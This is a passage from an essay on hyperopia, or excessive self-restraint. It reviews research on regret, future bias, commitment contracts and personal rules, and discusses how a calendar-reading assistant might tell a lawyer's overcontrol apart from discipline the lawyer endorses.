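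The winter-break result is based on 69 students and 24 alumni, so it needs independent replication, but replications are hard to find. Related work has mostly concerned the regret people expect rather than what they actually feel. Keinan and Kivetz's later *Remedying Hyperopia* examines how expected regret changes purchases, and includes field experiments at a shopping mall and over Thanksgiving. A University of Vienna thesis, *Regulatory Focus and Timing of Self-Control Regrets*, starts from the same finding about expected regret.

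### Why later regret is weak proof of a mistake

Keinan and Kivetz asked different people about recent and distant choices, so they did not observe any one person's regret changing. The choices may also have differed in kind. Someone asked to recall a choice between work and pleasure from five years ago will probably remember a missed wedding more readily than a missed film. The winter-break study partly avoids this problem by asking only about winter breaks, but a student remembering last year's break has also had another year to learn how the exams went.

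Even a real change of mind would not show whether the earlier or the later self was right. Suppose a student gives up a weekend trip worth 6 to do revision worth 8, which is the better choice. Twenty years later, the former student has the degree but can't tell how much that weekend's revision contributed to it. If the revision now seems to have been worth 2 and the trip still seems worth 6, the former student will regret a good decision. People often find it harder to identify what they gained from restraint than what they missed.

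Guilt raises a similar difficulty. Keinan and Kivetz see its fading as a gain in perspective, and they may be right, since guilt about a harmless pleasure is a poor guide. But guilt can also fade because people forget the bad effects of an indulgence, so the fading alone doesn't show that they are judging it more clearly.

People also expect this pattern before they have lived through it. Keinan and Kivetz asked 119 train travellers to imagine choosing between chocolate cake and fruit salad, and to say which choice they would regret more. Of those who looked one day ahead, 27 percent named the salad, compared with 78 percent of those who looked five years ahead. Hardly anyone can have regretted a real fruit salad five years later, so these answers probably reflect a common belief that people look back and wish they had enjoyed themselves more. That belief may also influence what people say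 about their real pasts.

Finally, Keinan and Kivetz chose to study dilemmas, which are close decisions in which the indulgence has real value. They distinguish these from lapses, in which people know they are doing the wrong thing. Almost nobody feels they missed out by avoiding a lapse, for example by getting up on time or turning off the television at night. Keinan and Kivetz also accept that compulsive buyers and longtime smokers are likely to regret indulging. We therefore can't tell from their results what share of all self-control problems involve too much restraint.

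The regret studies make it hard to believe that excessive restraint never happens, because some people look back on choices they actually made and wish they had worked less. To call those choices hyperopia, we would also need to know what the person had planned or endorsed at the time, which Keinan and Kivetz did not ask.

### People who become more patient as the choice draws near

Experiments that ask people to choose between sooner and later rewards come closer to measuring how many are affected, because they classify each participant. Researchers asked customers of the Green Bank in the Philippines whether they would rather have 200 pesos immediately or 300 in a month. About 15 minutes later, they asked the same people to choose between 200 pesos in six months and 300 in seven. Follow-up questions with other amounts gave a finer measure of patience. The sums were hypothetical but not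 trivial, since the median household lived on 350 pesos a day.

Of the 1,762 customers who answered, 27.5 percent were less patient about the immediate choice than about the distant one, which suggests present bias. Another 19.8 percent were more patient about the immediate choice, which suggests future bias. But these labels describe only the customers' answers, and hyperopia is only one possible cause of a future-biased answer.

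The figures differ in other groups. Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger's *Present-Biased Preferences and Credit Card Borrowing* (2010) used real payments to test lower-income Americans who had come for help with their tax returns. Just over a third were present-biased and about a tenth were future-biased.

Careless answers can produce either pattern. Suppose nobody is biased, but everyone has a 10 percent chance of answering each of the two questions wrongly. Then 9 percent will get only the immediate question wrong, and another 9 percent only the distant one. So 18 percent of a consistent group will look biased, half in each direction.

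If noise adds about the same share n in both directions, the observed figures are roughly

observed present bias = p + n

observed future bias = f + n

where p and f are the true shares. Subtracting one line from the other removes the noise. For the Green Bank customers, p − f is 27.5 − 19.8, or 7.7 percentage points. But f itself could be anything from 0 to 19.8 percent. If it is 0, then only 7.7 percent of the customers were truly present-biased, and most of the apparent present bias was noise too. A researcher can't dismiss the future-biased answers as mistakes and then take the present-biased ones at face value.

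The researchers who questioned the bank's customers thought the future-biased answers were mostly noise. Little else about the customers predicted these answers, whereas present-biased answers predicted who would open a savings account that locked up their money. But a locked savings account is for people who save too little. Someone who saves too much doesn't need a lock and has little reason to fear one, so it is unclear whether they should be more or less likely than average to open one. An account reserved for holidays would have been a better test of whether the future-biased answers were noise.

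Using money adds another source of error, because people's choices between payments partly reflect their finances. In the Philippine survey, women who were in a high-income month but expected a low-income month half a year later were more likely to give future-biased answers. This is sensible budgeting, since a woman with plenty of cash can now afford to wait a month for the extra 100 pesos, but may need money quickly in six months.

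A person who plans to take the quicker payment in a later month keeps to her plan if she takes it when that month comes. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separated such cases from real changes of mind. A test done in one sitting compares a person's answers about two pairs of dates, but Halevy also checked whether people's later choices matched their earlier ones. At least half of the participants were consistent over time, yet only three-quarters of this group gave matching answers about the two pairs of dates. About half of those who changed their minds gave matching answers.

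Suppose that 50 out of 100 participants are consistent, meaning that they keep to their plans. About 12 of them will fail the one-sitting test, and so will about 25 of the 50 inconsistent participants. So about a third of the people whom the test labels as biased are not biased, and the test misses half of those who depart from their plans. Halevy's results cover reversals in general, but nothing suggests that a one-sitting test is better at detecting future bias.

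Some methods find far more future bias. Takeuchi (2011), in *Non-parametric test of time consistency*, assumed no particular mathematical form for how people discount or how much they enjoy extra money, and found future bias in about two-thirds of subjects. The estimated discount curve falls slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. People with such a curve hardly mind a short wait from today, but mind the next stretch of waiting more.

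Takeuchi (2012) found the same shape in a follow-up with 37 subjects, reported in *Time Discounting*. Takeuchi argues that earlier researchers seldom reported future bias because the usual comparisons between two payments do not easily identify it. If the curve has this shape, long delays would also tend to hide the effect, because they skip the early stretch, where discounting is slow. But these were laboratory choices about money, and being relaxed about waiting a few days for a payment doesn't show that a person can't take a day off.

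### What the averages can hide

Averages across many experiments point toward present bias. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, combined 86 studies. After correcting for selective reporting, they estimated an average β of 0.938 for money and 0.750 for other rewards. Bias was stronger for things like food than for effort, and stronger for effort than for money.

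The figures for non-money rewards matter most here because savings and credit distort them much less. They suggest that most people do not routinely refuse immediate pleasures they had planned to enjoy. Cheung (2020) tested 697 Chinese high-school students with both money and food and found strong present bias for both. Students who were more biased about one tended to be more biased about the other, which would be unlikely if the measurements were pure noise.

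An earlier version of the meta-analysis, *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (2021), sorted the individual estimates by direction. It contained 68 estimates for money and 13 for other rewards.

| Result of the estimate | Money | Other rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Present bias | 57% | 77% |
| No clear bias | 36% | 23% |
| Future bias | 7% | 0% |

These shares count estimates rather than people, and nearly every estimate describes a whole group. If a fifth of the participants have a β of 1.3 and the rest have 0.9, the group average is 0.98, and a researcher would probably report no clear bias.

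The low average β for non-money rewards, 0.75, is harder to reconcile with a sizeable minority whose β is above 1. If a fifth of people had a β of 1.3 for such rewards, everyone else would have to average about 0.61, which is possible but would be a severe bias. A smaller minority, or one whose β is only slightly above 1, would fit the average more easily.

Some evidence of future bias probably goes unreported. Cheung and colleagues found signs that, in experiments with money, estimates showing strong present bias were more likely to be reported. Economists may be more likely to suspect a fault in the experiment when they get a β of 1.1 than when they get 0.8, which fits a well-known theory. Correcting for selective reporting raised the 2021 average β for money from 0.82 to 0.87, still well below 1.

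On the other hand, experiments may overstate how common excessive restraint is, because many use students from leading universities, who got there partly by putting off pleasure. Cheung and colleagues found stronger present bias in the general adult population than among university students, so student samples may contain a larger share of hyperopic people.

### Contracts to go to the gym less

Commitment contracts offer a different kind of evidence. People who expect to keep to their plans have nothing to gain from a contract that can only cost them money, so someone who signs one seems to be admitting to a self-control problem. The type of contract should show which problem it is, such as whether a gym member expects to be lazy (a contract to go more) or to overdo it (a contract to go less).

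Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, tried this with 1,248 gym members. A member might choose between an unconditional $80 and $80 paid only if they visited the gym at least twelve times in four weeks. The condition could never earn the member anything extra. Carrera and colleagues also offered payments that depended on making *fewer* than a set number of visits.

Many members accepted contracts to visit the gym more, and the contracts increased their exercise. But about half of those who accepted a contract for more visits also accepted one for fewer. It is hard to see how so many members could need protection from both too little and too much exercise in the same month, though a few may have had complicated reasons. Carrera and colleagues conclude that part of the demand came from noise in how people valued the contracts and from mistaken beliefs about their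 own self-control. Accepting a contract was also only weakly related to separate measures of whether a member's choices were inconsistent over time.

The raw numbers can be misleading. Suppose that 20 out of 100 gym members know they skip the gym too often and want help. Another 20 accept any contract, perhaps because they misread it, want to please the researchers or feel that contracts are good for people. Then 40 members accept a contract for more visits, and 20 of them also accept one for fewer, although nobody in the gym exercises too much.

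The same noise doubles the apparent number of members who exercise too little, from 20 to 40. The researchers could not have noticed this if they had offered only the contract for more visits, as most commercial schemes do. The opposite contract is useful even if real over-exercisers are rare, because it gives a rough estimate of how many people will accept any contract they are offered. Anyone looking for real over-exercisers would do better to start with members who accepted only the contract for fewer visits and ask them why.

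Kivetz and Simonson's respondents, who chose luxury prizes over cash, are more persuasive because they typically gave a relevant reason for committing themselves to indulgence. But a lottery prize is a special case, since a person may welcome an unexpected luxury without thinking they have too few luxuries in their ordinary life.

Low demand for commitments to indulge would not prove that hyperopia is rare, either. In a laboratory experiment, the economist Bousquet asked people to predict how they would divide payments between dates, and later had them do it. Most were unbiased and predicted their choices accurately. The rest, whether present-biased or future-biased, tended to underestimate their bias. Lawyers who cancel every weekend off but always expect to take the next one have no reason to sign a contract that penalises going to the office, so they would never appear in figures on demand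 for such commitments.

### High self-control and wellbeing

If excessive restraint were common, we might expect people with the most self-control to be less happy than those with a moderate amount. Wiese, Tay and colleagues (2018), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, looked for this pattern in six studies with more than 5,000 participants in total. They used both people's descriptions of themselves and ratings by others, and some participants reported their feelings during the day or reconstructed the previous day episode by episode.

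The usual test fits a curve of the form

wellbeing = a + b × self-control + c × (self-control)²

If c is negative, each additional point of self-control helps less than the last. Wellbeing peaks where self-control equals −b/2c and falls beyond that. A negative c alone doesn't show that too much self-control lowers wellbeing, because the peak may lie beyond the top of the scale. With b at 1.2 and c at −0.1, for example, the peak is at 6, but the scale may only run from 1 to 5.

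Wiese and colleagues found that people with more self-control generally reported more wellbeing, with little evidence that wellbeing declined at the highest levels of self-control. This is the strongest evidence against the view that high self-control is routinely harmful. Their samples were much larger than Keinan and Kivetz's, and they measured how people's lives were going rather than how people felt about one remembered choice.

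The result is still compatible with a sizeable overcontrolled minority. Suppose that, among people who move from 4 to 5 on the scale, 85 percent gain 0.3 points of wellbeing and 15 percent lose a full point. The average change is 0.255 − 0.15, or about +0.1, so average wellbeing keeps rising to the top of the scale even though the minority is much worse off. To find these people, researchers would have to look at individuals, for instance with the tests that clinicians use for overcontrol.

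The Brief Self-Control Scale, a questionnaire psychologists often use, may also miss them. It asks people how well statements such as "I refuse things that are bad for me" describe them. Someone who also refuses things that are good for them has no way to say so. Other items ask about bad habits, laziness and fun that gets in the way of work. A high score mostly means that a person has few problems with impulsiveness, which is pleasant for almost anyone. It doesn't show whether they can stop working when they have decided to.

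This affects how to interpret the happy high scorers. Someone who works hard all week and takes Saturday off as planned has excellent self-control. If the lawyer who can't leave the office gets the same score, the questionnaire doesn't separate discipline that people endorse from overcontrol, and the wellbeing of the disciplined people could easily hide the unhappiness of the overcontrolled ones. Some overcontrolled lawyers might even score low, because they feel they should be doing more and rate themselves as undisciplined.

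Cause and effect are uncertain too. Self-control may make people happier, but happy people may also find it easier to control themselves, and a stable job or good health may help with both. Wiese and colleagues' results held after they adjusted for demographic and psychological differences, which rules out some of these explanations but not all. The results are evidence against a general warning that people should have less self-control, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a particular person is using self-control for something worthwhile.

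### How wide the range is

The evidence is consistent with anywhere from almost nobody to about one person in five having hyperopia that shows up as a departure from their own plans. The upper figure comes from the Green Bank customers and holds only if none of their future-biased answers were noise or sensible budgeting, which is unlikely. The lower figure holds only if all of them were, which is hard to accept entirely because some people regret work they actually chose, or choose a luxury because they know they would never buy it. Takeuchi's estimate of two-thirds is well above this range, but it depends on an unusual method and on choices about money.

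Within the range, the true figure seems more likely to be several percent than 20 percent, mainly because the average β for food and other non-money rewards is so low. Present bias is probably more common. Present-biased answers outnumbered future-biased ones by about 1.4 to 1 in the Philippines and by more than three to one in Meier and Sprenger's American sample. But these ratios depend on how reliable the tests are, and noise pulls them toward one to one.

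Neither figure measures how often people restrain themselves too much. Someone who is balanced overall may still cancel a walk they should have taken, so the share of people who sometimes deny themselves too much could be large even if the share with a lasting tendency to do so is small. Single cases are also hard to classify, because a person who lets a restaurant gift certificate expire may have felt guilty about using it or may have put off booking a table.

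The range also leaves out people whose plans are too strict, such as the lawyer who always plans to work on Saturday and always does. Such a person would count as unbiased in all of these time-preference experiments, would have no use for a commitment contract, and might score near the top of a self-control questionnaire. There is no reliable estimate of how many people live like this and would, on reflection, wish they didn't.

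## Telling overcontrol apart from endorsed discipline

Suppose an assistant can read a lawyer's calendar and finds that the lawyer has worked every weekend for a year. There are at least five possible explanations, and help that suits one may be useless or insulting if another is true.

The lawyer may prefer the work to anything else on offer, in which case there is nothing to correct. Or the pressure may come from outside: a lawyer with a large mortgage and a demanding boss may long for a free Saturday and be unable to take one. Help renegotiating the workload would do more for this lawyer than a suggestion to go for a walk.

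Or the lawyer may have planned badly because they wrongly predicted what they would enjoy. Some people expect a free weekend to be dull, and others expect to enjoy their leisure much more after the next promotion. Both can be mistaken, and an assistant might help by reminding them how their last few free days went.

The lawyer may also be following a personal rule, such as never leaving the week's work unfinished, and fear that one Saturday off will lead to many. Finally, the lawyer may have a β above 1, and so keep planning walks and cancelling them on the day. A reminder of the plan might be enough for someone with a β above 1, but probably not for someone who fears that one walk will lead to many more Saturdays off.

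One cause can also lead to another. A lawyer who starts working weekends to meet a deadline may adopt a rule to get through it, then keep the rule after the deadline has passed. Personal rules need the fullest explanation because they can make an impatient person seem to give the future too much weight.

### Why one Saturday off can seem dangerous

The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues in *The Dangers of Willpower* (1999) that personal rules work because people treat each choice as evidence of how they will choose later. One sweet hardly affects a diet, but eating it shows the dieter what they will probably do tomorrow, and if they expect to give in then, they have less reason to hold out today.

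Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both keep cooperating, but each can gain in the short run by cheating. In a diet, the players are the same person on successive days. Sticking to the diet today is worthwhile only if the dieter can expect to stick to it later, so deciding whether to eat one sweet becomes a decision about the whole diet.

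This gives people much more motivation than a single sweet could, but Ainslie thinks it also has drawbacks. People start to judge a choice by the precedent it sets instead of by what it brings them. A lapse does more damage, because they take it as a sign that the rule has failed. They also have a motive to misperceive what they are doing, and they may keep a rule that is against their longest-range interests.

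Clear boundaries make rules easier to keep. Ainslie notes that someone giving up heroin can draw a line between some and none, but someone trying not to overeat has to make a judgment at every meal. By the same reasoning, "work every Saturday" is easier to keep than "work on Saturdays when it's worth it", even if the looser rule would serve the lawyer better.

How much a lapse matters also depends on how much the person fears it. Ainslie says that a smoker who is "just trying to cut down" may smoke more in some weeks without much harm to their willpower, but that one who is desperate to stop may treat every cigarette as a crucial test and give up trying after smoking one.

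In *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004), Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole turned this idea into a formal model to explain why people would learn anything new about themselves from a lapse. In their model, everyone is impatient, but people don't know exactly how impatient. They find out how strong their will is while resisting a temptation, but can't recall it later.

Bénabou and Tirole defend this assumption with evidence that people remember pain, hunger and craving poorly once the feeling has passed, and often remember their motives as better than they were. Actions are easier to remember, so people judge their willpower by what they did.

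The model covers two days. Each morning, a person either takes the easy option or attempts something demanding. Anyone who attempts it must decide in the afternoon whether to carry on or give up. If people conclude from the first day that their will is weak, they may not even try on the second. Giving up on the first day can therefore cost them the second day's benefit too. In a slightly simplified form, they carry on if

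pleasure given up now < β × (later benefit + λ × value of self-trust)

Here λ is the chance that they will remember the lapse, and the value of self-trust is what they would lose later if they stopped believing in their willpower.

The student with a β of 0.7 has to choose between a pleasure worth 6 and a later benefit of 8. Without the last term, the right-hand side is 5.6 and the student watches the series. If the student is sure to remember the lapse and self-trust is worth 2, the right-hand side rises to 7 and the student revises as planned, so the rule corrects present bias without an app or a fine.

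The same mechanism can lead a lawyer to work instead of taking a walk. Suppose the lawyer has a β of 0.9, the walk is worth 10 and working brings a later benefit of 8. Without any concern about self-trust, the lawyer compares 10 with 7.2 (0.9 × 8) and takes the walk. But if self-trust is worth 4 and the lawyer would count the walk as a lapse, the lawyer compares 10 with 10.8 (0.9 × 12) and works.

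An observer who knew nothing about the rule would infer that the lawyer had a β of at least 1.25, because only then would a benefit of 8 outweigh a pleasure of 10. Bénabou and Tirole make the same point about misers, workaholics and people with anorexia, who may seem to have a β above 1 when they really fear that their β is too low.

The lawyer's fear is partly self-fulfilling. Going for the walk would damage their self-trust only because they would count it as a sign of weakness. If they saw it as a reasonable exception, they could go walking, keep their confidence and return to work on the next ordinary Saturday.

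### When a useful rule becomes compulsive

In a second version of Bénabou and Tirole's model, the burden of carrying on varies. It is modest on most days but heavy on some, such as when the person is ill or has an important family occasion. The best rule would usually be one that people keep on ordinary days and suspend on exceptional ones. But people may be unable to sustain such a rule if they can't trust their own judgment about which days are exceptional.

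A stricter rule that allows no exceptions usefully makes weak-willed people work on ordinary days, but it also makes strong-willed people work on days when they should stop. In a third pattern, which Bénabou and Tirole call compulsive, weak-willed people give in every time, so the rule doesn't help them. Strong-willed people never stop, even when they should, because they would see stopping as a sign of weak will.

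Compulsion is most likely in people with little confidence in their willpower, because they can't give themselves the benefit of the doubt and have to keep proving it. Confident people may or may not be compulsive, depending on what they believe time off reveals. If they believe that only a weak person would take a Saturday off, strong-willed people will avoid taking one because it would look like weakness. If they believe that any sensible person would take time off for a good reason, doing so reveals little about their willpower. Either belief can sustain itself, but they are better off with the more forgiving one.

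People are also more prone to compulsion when they can't check their excuses later. A lawyer who remembers skipping work for a family emergency, but not how serious it was, may suspect it was just an excuse. Bénabou and Tirole predict that weak-willed people will use such vague memories to let themselves off more often, while strong-willed people will distrust their own excuses and become stricter.

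Each choice matters more to people who see it as evidence of their general character. Someone whose resolution is "I always stick to my choices" may feel that skipping a gym session also threatens their discipline at work. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that some people protect themselves by admitting they are hopeless in one area, such as exercise, so that failures there don't count against them elsewhere.

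The model implies that an assistant should treat rule-followers differently from people with a β above 1. A lawyer who lives by a strict rule may hear "you deserve a rest" as the kind of excuse the rule is meant to exclude. It might help more to write down on Wednesday why this Saturday is an exception and when normal work will resume, so that the lawyer can check the note instead of relying on a doubtful memory.

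In the model, remembering lapses strengthens the self-control of people who tend to give in, but some compulsive people would be better off if they could forget their lapses altogether. An app that displays an unbroken streak of working days could therefore help the student but harm the lawyer.

Bénabou and Tirole acknowledge that no study had directly tested the model's claim that concern for self-reputation enforces personal rules. The closest experiment they found was by Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello. For each participant, Kirby and Guastello first identified a smaller payment today and a larger one in six days that brought out present bias. They then told participants they would face the same choice four more times over the next 40 days and could choose differently each time.

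That information alone led 33 percent to wait for the larger payment. When the researchers also suggested that today's choice was the best guide to later ones, 46 percent waited, though the sample was too small to show that the suggestion made a difference. People seem to treat one choice as evidence about the next. But Kirby and Guastello studied people becoming more patient and did not test whether the same habit can make someone work too much.

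### Comparing what people do with what they planned

An assistant could start by looking for plans the person made and then dropped. It would need to know what the lawyer intended on Wednesday, what they did on Saturday and what they learned in between. A cancelled walk is weak evidence of overcontrol if a client called or it rained heavily.

One cancellation is weak evidence of overcontrol, even if there was no obvious reason for it. Suppose the lawyer has a good reason to cancel one planned day off in five. If these reasons arise independently, then even without any bias, the lawyer will cancel at least five out of ten planned days off about 3 percent of the time. Someone who plans one free day a fortnight would need about five months to collect those ten cases. Good reasons also tend to cluster, as when a trial lasts for weeks, so the true chance of a false alarm is higher.

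A pattern of dropped plans is still useful, because it relies on the lawyer's standard and not the designer's. But it doesn't identify the cause. The lawyer might have a β above 1, feel guilty on Saturday mornings, or be afraid of setting a precedent. The lawyer might also never have meant to follow the plan, for example if they put the walk in the calendar to please a spouse.

Like the long-run criterion, this test misses people who never plan to rest. A strict rule may also affect both what people write in the calendar on Wednesday and what they do on Saturday.

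### Asking people what they endorse

The simplest alternative is to ask the lawyer at a calm moment. An assistant could show how many weekends the lawyer worked this year, what those hours earned and which invitations the lawyer turned down, then ask whether the lawyer would choose the same again. Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh (2020), in *Exerting Self-Control ≠ Sacrificing Pleasure*, give a good reason to ask instead of judging from behaviour alone.

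A review of 125 articles reporting 291 experiments on self-control and food found that in about 96 percent of the experiments, researchers treated eating something tasty as a failure of self-control, or eating something healthier as a success. Two-thirds of the experiments assumed that participants cared more about health than pleasure. By this measure, a miserable person who can never bring themselves to eat a slice of cake has more self-control than a contented person who enjoys one.

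Vosgerau and colleagues argue that a self-control failure is a choice that violates a more important long-term goal and that the person expects to regret. Giving up pleasure is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-control. To test whether ordinary people agree, they had 805 participants read about a man choosing a dessert. Some read that his choice went against a goal and that he was sure to regret it, while others read that it went against no goal and that he wouldn't regret it. The table shows the percentage who thought he would see his choice as a failure of self-control.

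| He chose | No conflict with a goal | Conflict with a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate cake | 9.0% | 81.7% |
| Fruit salad | 8.4% | 62.0% |

Participants cared more about the man's goals than about the type of dessert, but this doesn't quite show that they would recognise too much restraint as a failure. The man who regretted the fruit salad loved fruit but had chronic heartburn, and his doctor had told him to avoid acidic food. So he had given in to a pleasure, much like the man with the cake. Vosgerau and colleagues concede that readers may find the scenarios heavy-handed, and say that their argument is mainly theoretical.

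They also ran an experiment with real choices. About a week before mid-term exams, 93 students at a Korean university chose between a cinema voucher and a cheap pen. The voucher was valid only on the Saturday before the exams for some students, and only on the Saturday after for others. When asked to rate how much they would regret choosing the film, on a scale from 1 to 7, the first group averaged 4.6 and the second 3.2. So the same film may be a temptation before exams and a harmless treat after them, and to tell which, an assistant would need to know the exam date as well as how the student spent the evening.

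Just over half of the students with the earlier date took the voucher, and Vosgerau and colleagues count this as a failure of self-control. That judgment is harder to accept for each individual student, because everyone stated their expected regret before choosing, and those who expected the most may have been the ones who took the pen. Vosgerau and colleagues also found that most students valued academic success above films but would rather see a film that evening. They measured this in a separate group, and acknowledge that measuring it in the main group would have made them more confident.

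On one account, only the person can report a self-control problem with any authority, because an outsider doesn't know how the person ranks their goals. Hyperopia, on this view, is being tempted by frugality. A person who wants to enjoy life more but feels an immediate pull toward saving needs self-control to spend.

Expected regret is a poor guide for people with rigid rules. A lawyer who would feel guilty all weekend about taking a walk may expect to regret it more than another day at the office. By Vosgerau and colleagues' definition, taking the walk could be a self-control failure. But Keinan and Kivetz found that guilt about pleasure tends to fade over the years, so the lawyer may correctly predict how they will feel next week and still be wrong about how they will feel in ten years.

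### Seeing whether the rule bends

People usually adopt a rule for a reason, so an assistant could learn the reason and see whether they keep following the rule once it no longer applies. If the lawyer started working weekends to prepare for a trial that ended in March, whether the lawyer still works weekends in May helps distinguish overcontrol from endorsed discipline. To make this comparison, the assistant would need the lawyer's purpose, recorded in the lawyer's own words when the rule began, and some sign that the lawyer had achieved it.

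Endorsed discipline often leaves room for pleasure. *Beyond Resistance* (Wenzel et al., 2026) reanalysed 32,049 reports from 559 people in daily life. People with high self-control had fewer conflicts between their desires and their goals, and were selective about which desires they pursued. Both tendencies were associated with feeling better. A disciplined person who always refuses pleasures, even those that threaten none of their goals, is therefore somewhat unusual. But this pattern is an average, so it is weak evidence about why any one person refuses.

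Some good rules should allow no exceptions. A recovering alcoholic who refuses a champagne toast at a wedding may look rigid, but one glass, though it would do little harm in itself, might lead to a relapse. Someone who has relapsed before can judge that risk better than the host can. Bénabou and Tirole's strict rule likewise gives weak-willed people discipline they would lose if they allowed exceptions.

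A rule's purpose may also be hard to identify. Kant took his evening walk even in bad weather, according to the biographer Cowen cites. The rule may have outlived its purpose, or Kant may have thought the exercise was worth getting wet. Someone who started working weekends for a trial may have found they like the quiet office.

Trying one exception might be more informative. The lawyer could take a single Saturday off for a reason they accept in advance, and see whether they go back to work as usual. If they do, one day off is less dangerous than they feared. Bénabou and Tirole make the related point that people whose parents or society always forced them to persevere learn nothing about their own willpower, and so may lack the confidence to rely on it later. Nobody else enforces the lawyer's rule, but if they never take a day off, they can't find out whether they would go back to work afterwards.

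A trial would be irresponsible for the recovering alcoholic, so the assistant has to consider how much harm a lapse would do before suggesting a trial. The lawyer can also dismiss a successful trial as luck.

### Guilt, pressure and valued goals

Two people can keep the same rule for different reasons. Psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory distinguishes controlled motives, such as avoiding guilt, shame or other people's disapproval, from autonomous motives, such as enjoying an activity or valuing what it achieves. "I'd feel worthless if I stopped" suggests a controlled motive, and "I want this family to keep their home" suggests an autonomous one.

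An assistant might ask for the lawyer's reasons on several Saturdays and look for a pattern. It should ask before the lawyer decides, because people can easily find a respectable reason afterwards for what they did. But most people have mixed motives, and neither guilt nor enjoyment reliably distinguishes overcontrol from endorsed discipline. A father who would feel guilty about missing his daughter's concert may be right to go, and a researcher who loves the work may still ruin their health.

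Effort is an even less reliable way to tell the two apart. *The Hidden Values of Resisting Temptation* (Henden and Altehenger, 2025) connects the value of directly resisting temptation with effort, meaning and self-knowledge, so a person may reasonably endorse a struggle. But exerting self-control doesn't prove the person approves of the result. *Value-deflationist self-control* (Koi, 2026) notes that people sometimes seem to use self-control when they are ambivalent, or even against their better judgment. For example, a lawyer could make a great effort to stay at their desk while believing they should go home.

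People also differ in how satisfying they find restraint. Kokkoris, Hoelzl and Alós-Ferrer (2019), in *True to which self?*, studied satisfaction with resisting or giving in to temptation in two pilot studies and nine main studies, with 3,264 participants altogether. The more people relied on reason instead of feelings to make decisions, the more satisfied they were with restraint. A conference summary of the research, *Consumer Satisfaction with Resisting vs. Indulging Temptation* (2019), reports that people who relied more on their feelings were more satisfied with indulgence.

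Kokkoris and colleagues trace the difference to authenticity, the sense of being true to oneself, which they distinguish from acting as one usually does. The pattern didn't depend on how much self-control people had in general, so someone can be very good at restraint and still feel untrue to themselves whenever they exercise it.

An assistant could ask the lawyer whether working on Saturday felt true to who they are. A "no" would be a reason to look further, particularly if the lawyer gave it week after week. But neither answer would prove whether the work was a mistake. Someone who relies on their feelings may dislike an evening of revision and still be glad to have passed the exam. A person who has built their identity around hard work may feel authentic at the office even while the work harms them.

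### Whether people take the rest they plan, and enjoy it

People who endorse their discipline can usually stop when they mean to. An assistant could record whether a lawyer took a planned day off, whether they checked their work email during it, and how they rated it afterwards. If the lawyer goes walking but spends the day answering messages, they have followed the plan without getting much rest.

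Ratings are most useful for detecting bad predictions. Suppose the lawyer keeps predicting that a free Saturday will be a 4 out of 10, then rates it a 7. After several such days, they have good evidence that they underestimate how much they enjoy time off, and may want to revise their plans. This could identify a problem that comparing plans with behaviour would miss.

Low ratings are harder to interpret. The lawyer may really dislike leisure, or may have chosen the wrong kind. They may be depressed and enjoy very little, in which case they need a different sort of help. Overcontrol itself may have spoiled the day off, because guilt can ruin a first free Saturday for someone who would enjoy the fifth. Ainslie also argues in *Breakdown of Will* (2001) that a will that works too efficiently undermines appetite. If so, years of strict discipline could leave a person with little desire for the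 pleasures they have been refusing, and a bad day off would be weak evidence that they didn't need time off.

High ratings for days off don't prove overcontrol either, since most people would enjoy an extra free day. The lawyer might rate every Saturday off as a 9 and still reasonably decide that keeping the house is worth more.

### When people endorse their own overcontrol

Overcontrol is hardest to identify in people who sincerely approve of it. Suppose the lawyer never plans a walk, says calmly that work comes first, and doesn't wish to be different. The definition of overcontrol refers to what a person endorses, so it isn't obvious how this lawyer could be overcontrolled.

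In an influential 1971 account of endorsement, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished desires about things, such as a cigarette, from desires about one's own desires. A reluctant smoker craves a cigarette but wishes the craving did not move them to act, while a willing smoker has the same craving and is happy to act on it. For Frankfurt, an action is more fully a person's own when it comes from a desire they want to act on. Vosgerau and colleagues draw on this hierarchy when they say that some goals rank above others.

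The lawyer wants to work, and wants to be someone who puts work first. By Frankfurt's test, this is endorsed discipline and an assistant should leave it alone. There is a good case for this conclusion, because anyone who overrules the lawyer has to appeal to some other idea of a good life, probably their own, and the correction then no longer serves the lawyer's standard.

But the rule may have produced the endorsement. Bénabou and Tirole describe a rule of never looking for excuses, which makes sense for people who can easily convince themselves that almost any day is exceptional. They do better not to think about excuses at all, and the rule enforces itself, because if they later remember searching for an excuse, they will take the search as a sign that they had no good one.

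Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain how people protect useful resolutions, but it also suggests how a harmful rule could survive reflection. If the lawyer has learned to treat doubts about the rule as the beginning of a lapse, asking whether Saturday work is still worthwhile will feel like weakness. The lawyer may sincerely say "yes, I endorse this" without ever having considered the alternative. Frankfurt's hierarchy doesn't reveal the problem, because the higher desire agrees with the lower one, even if it does so partly because the rule discourages the lawyer from questioning it.

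Taken too far, this reply would justify overriding almost anyone, because everyone's endorsements are shaped by their past. A violinist may love practising because her parents made her practise, but the love is still hers. The reply also becomes impossible to refute if an observer takes "no" as an admission of overcontrol and "yes" as a symptom of it.

An assistant would therefore need some reason to doubt this lawyer's endorsement. It could ask what would make a free Saturday worthwhile, or whether the lawyer would recommend the same schedule to a younger colleague. Someone who has thought about the schedule should be able to answer, even if the answer is that nothing would. If the lawyer becomes alarmed at the question, or says that people who ask such things are making excuses, this is weak evidence that the endorsement is itself a product of overcontrol. It is weak because people also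 get annoyed with software that asks personal questions.

Seeing whether the endorsement survives a change of circumstances would give better evidence. A lawyer who takes a few weeks off, sleeps properly and still wants to go back to working every weekend probably does endorse it. If they return saying that they can't believe how they were living, their earlier approval should count for less. But an assistant can't require anyone to take time off, and a person who never does may remain impossible to classify.

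Outsiders are also biased about whose restraint is genuine. In *Authentic for Thee But Not for Me*, Garrison, Rivera and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge impulsive and self-controlled actions in hypothetical scenarios. Participants tended to see impulsive actions as more authentic when others did them, but self-control as more authentic when they imagined doing it themselves. A follow-up only partly replicated this difference. If designers share this tendency, they may be too quick to believe that the "real" lawyer wants to go walking, while seeing their own late nights as an expression of who they are.

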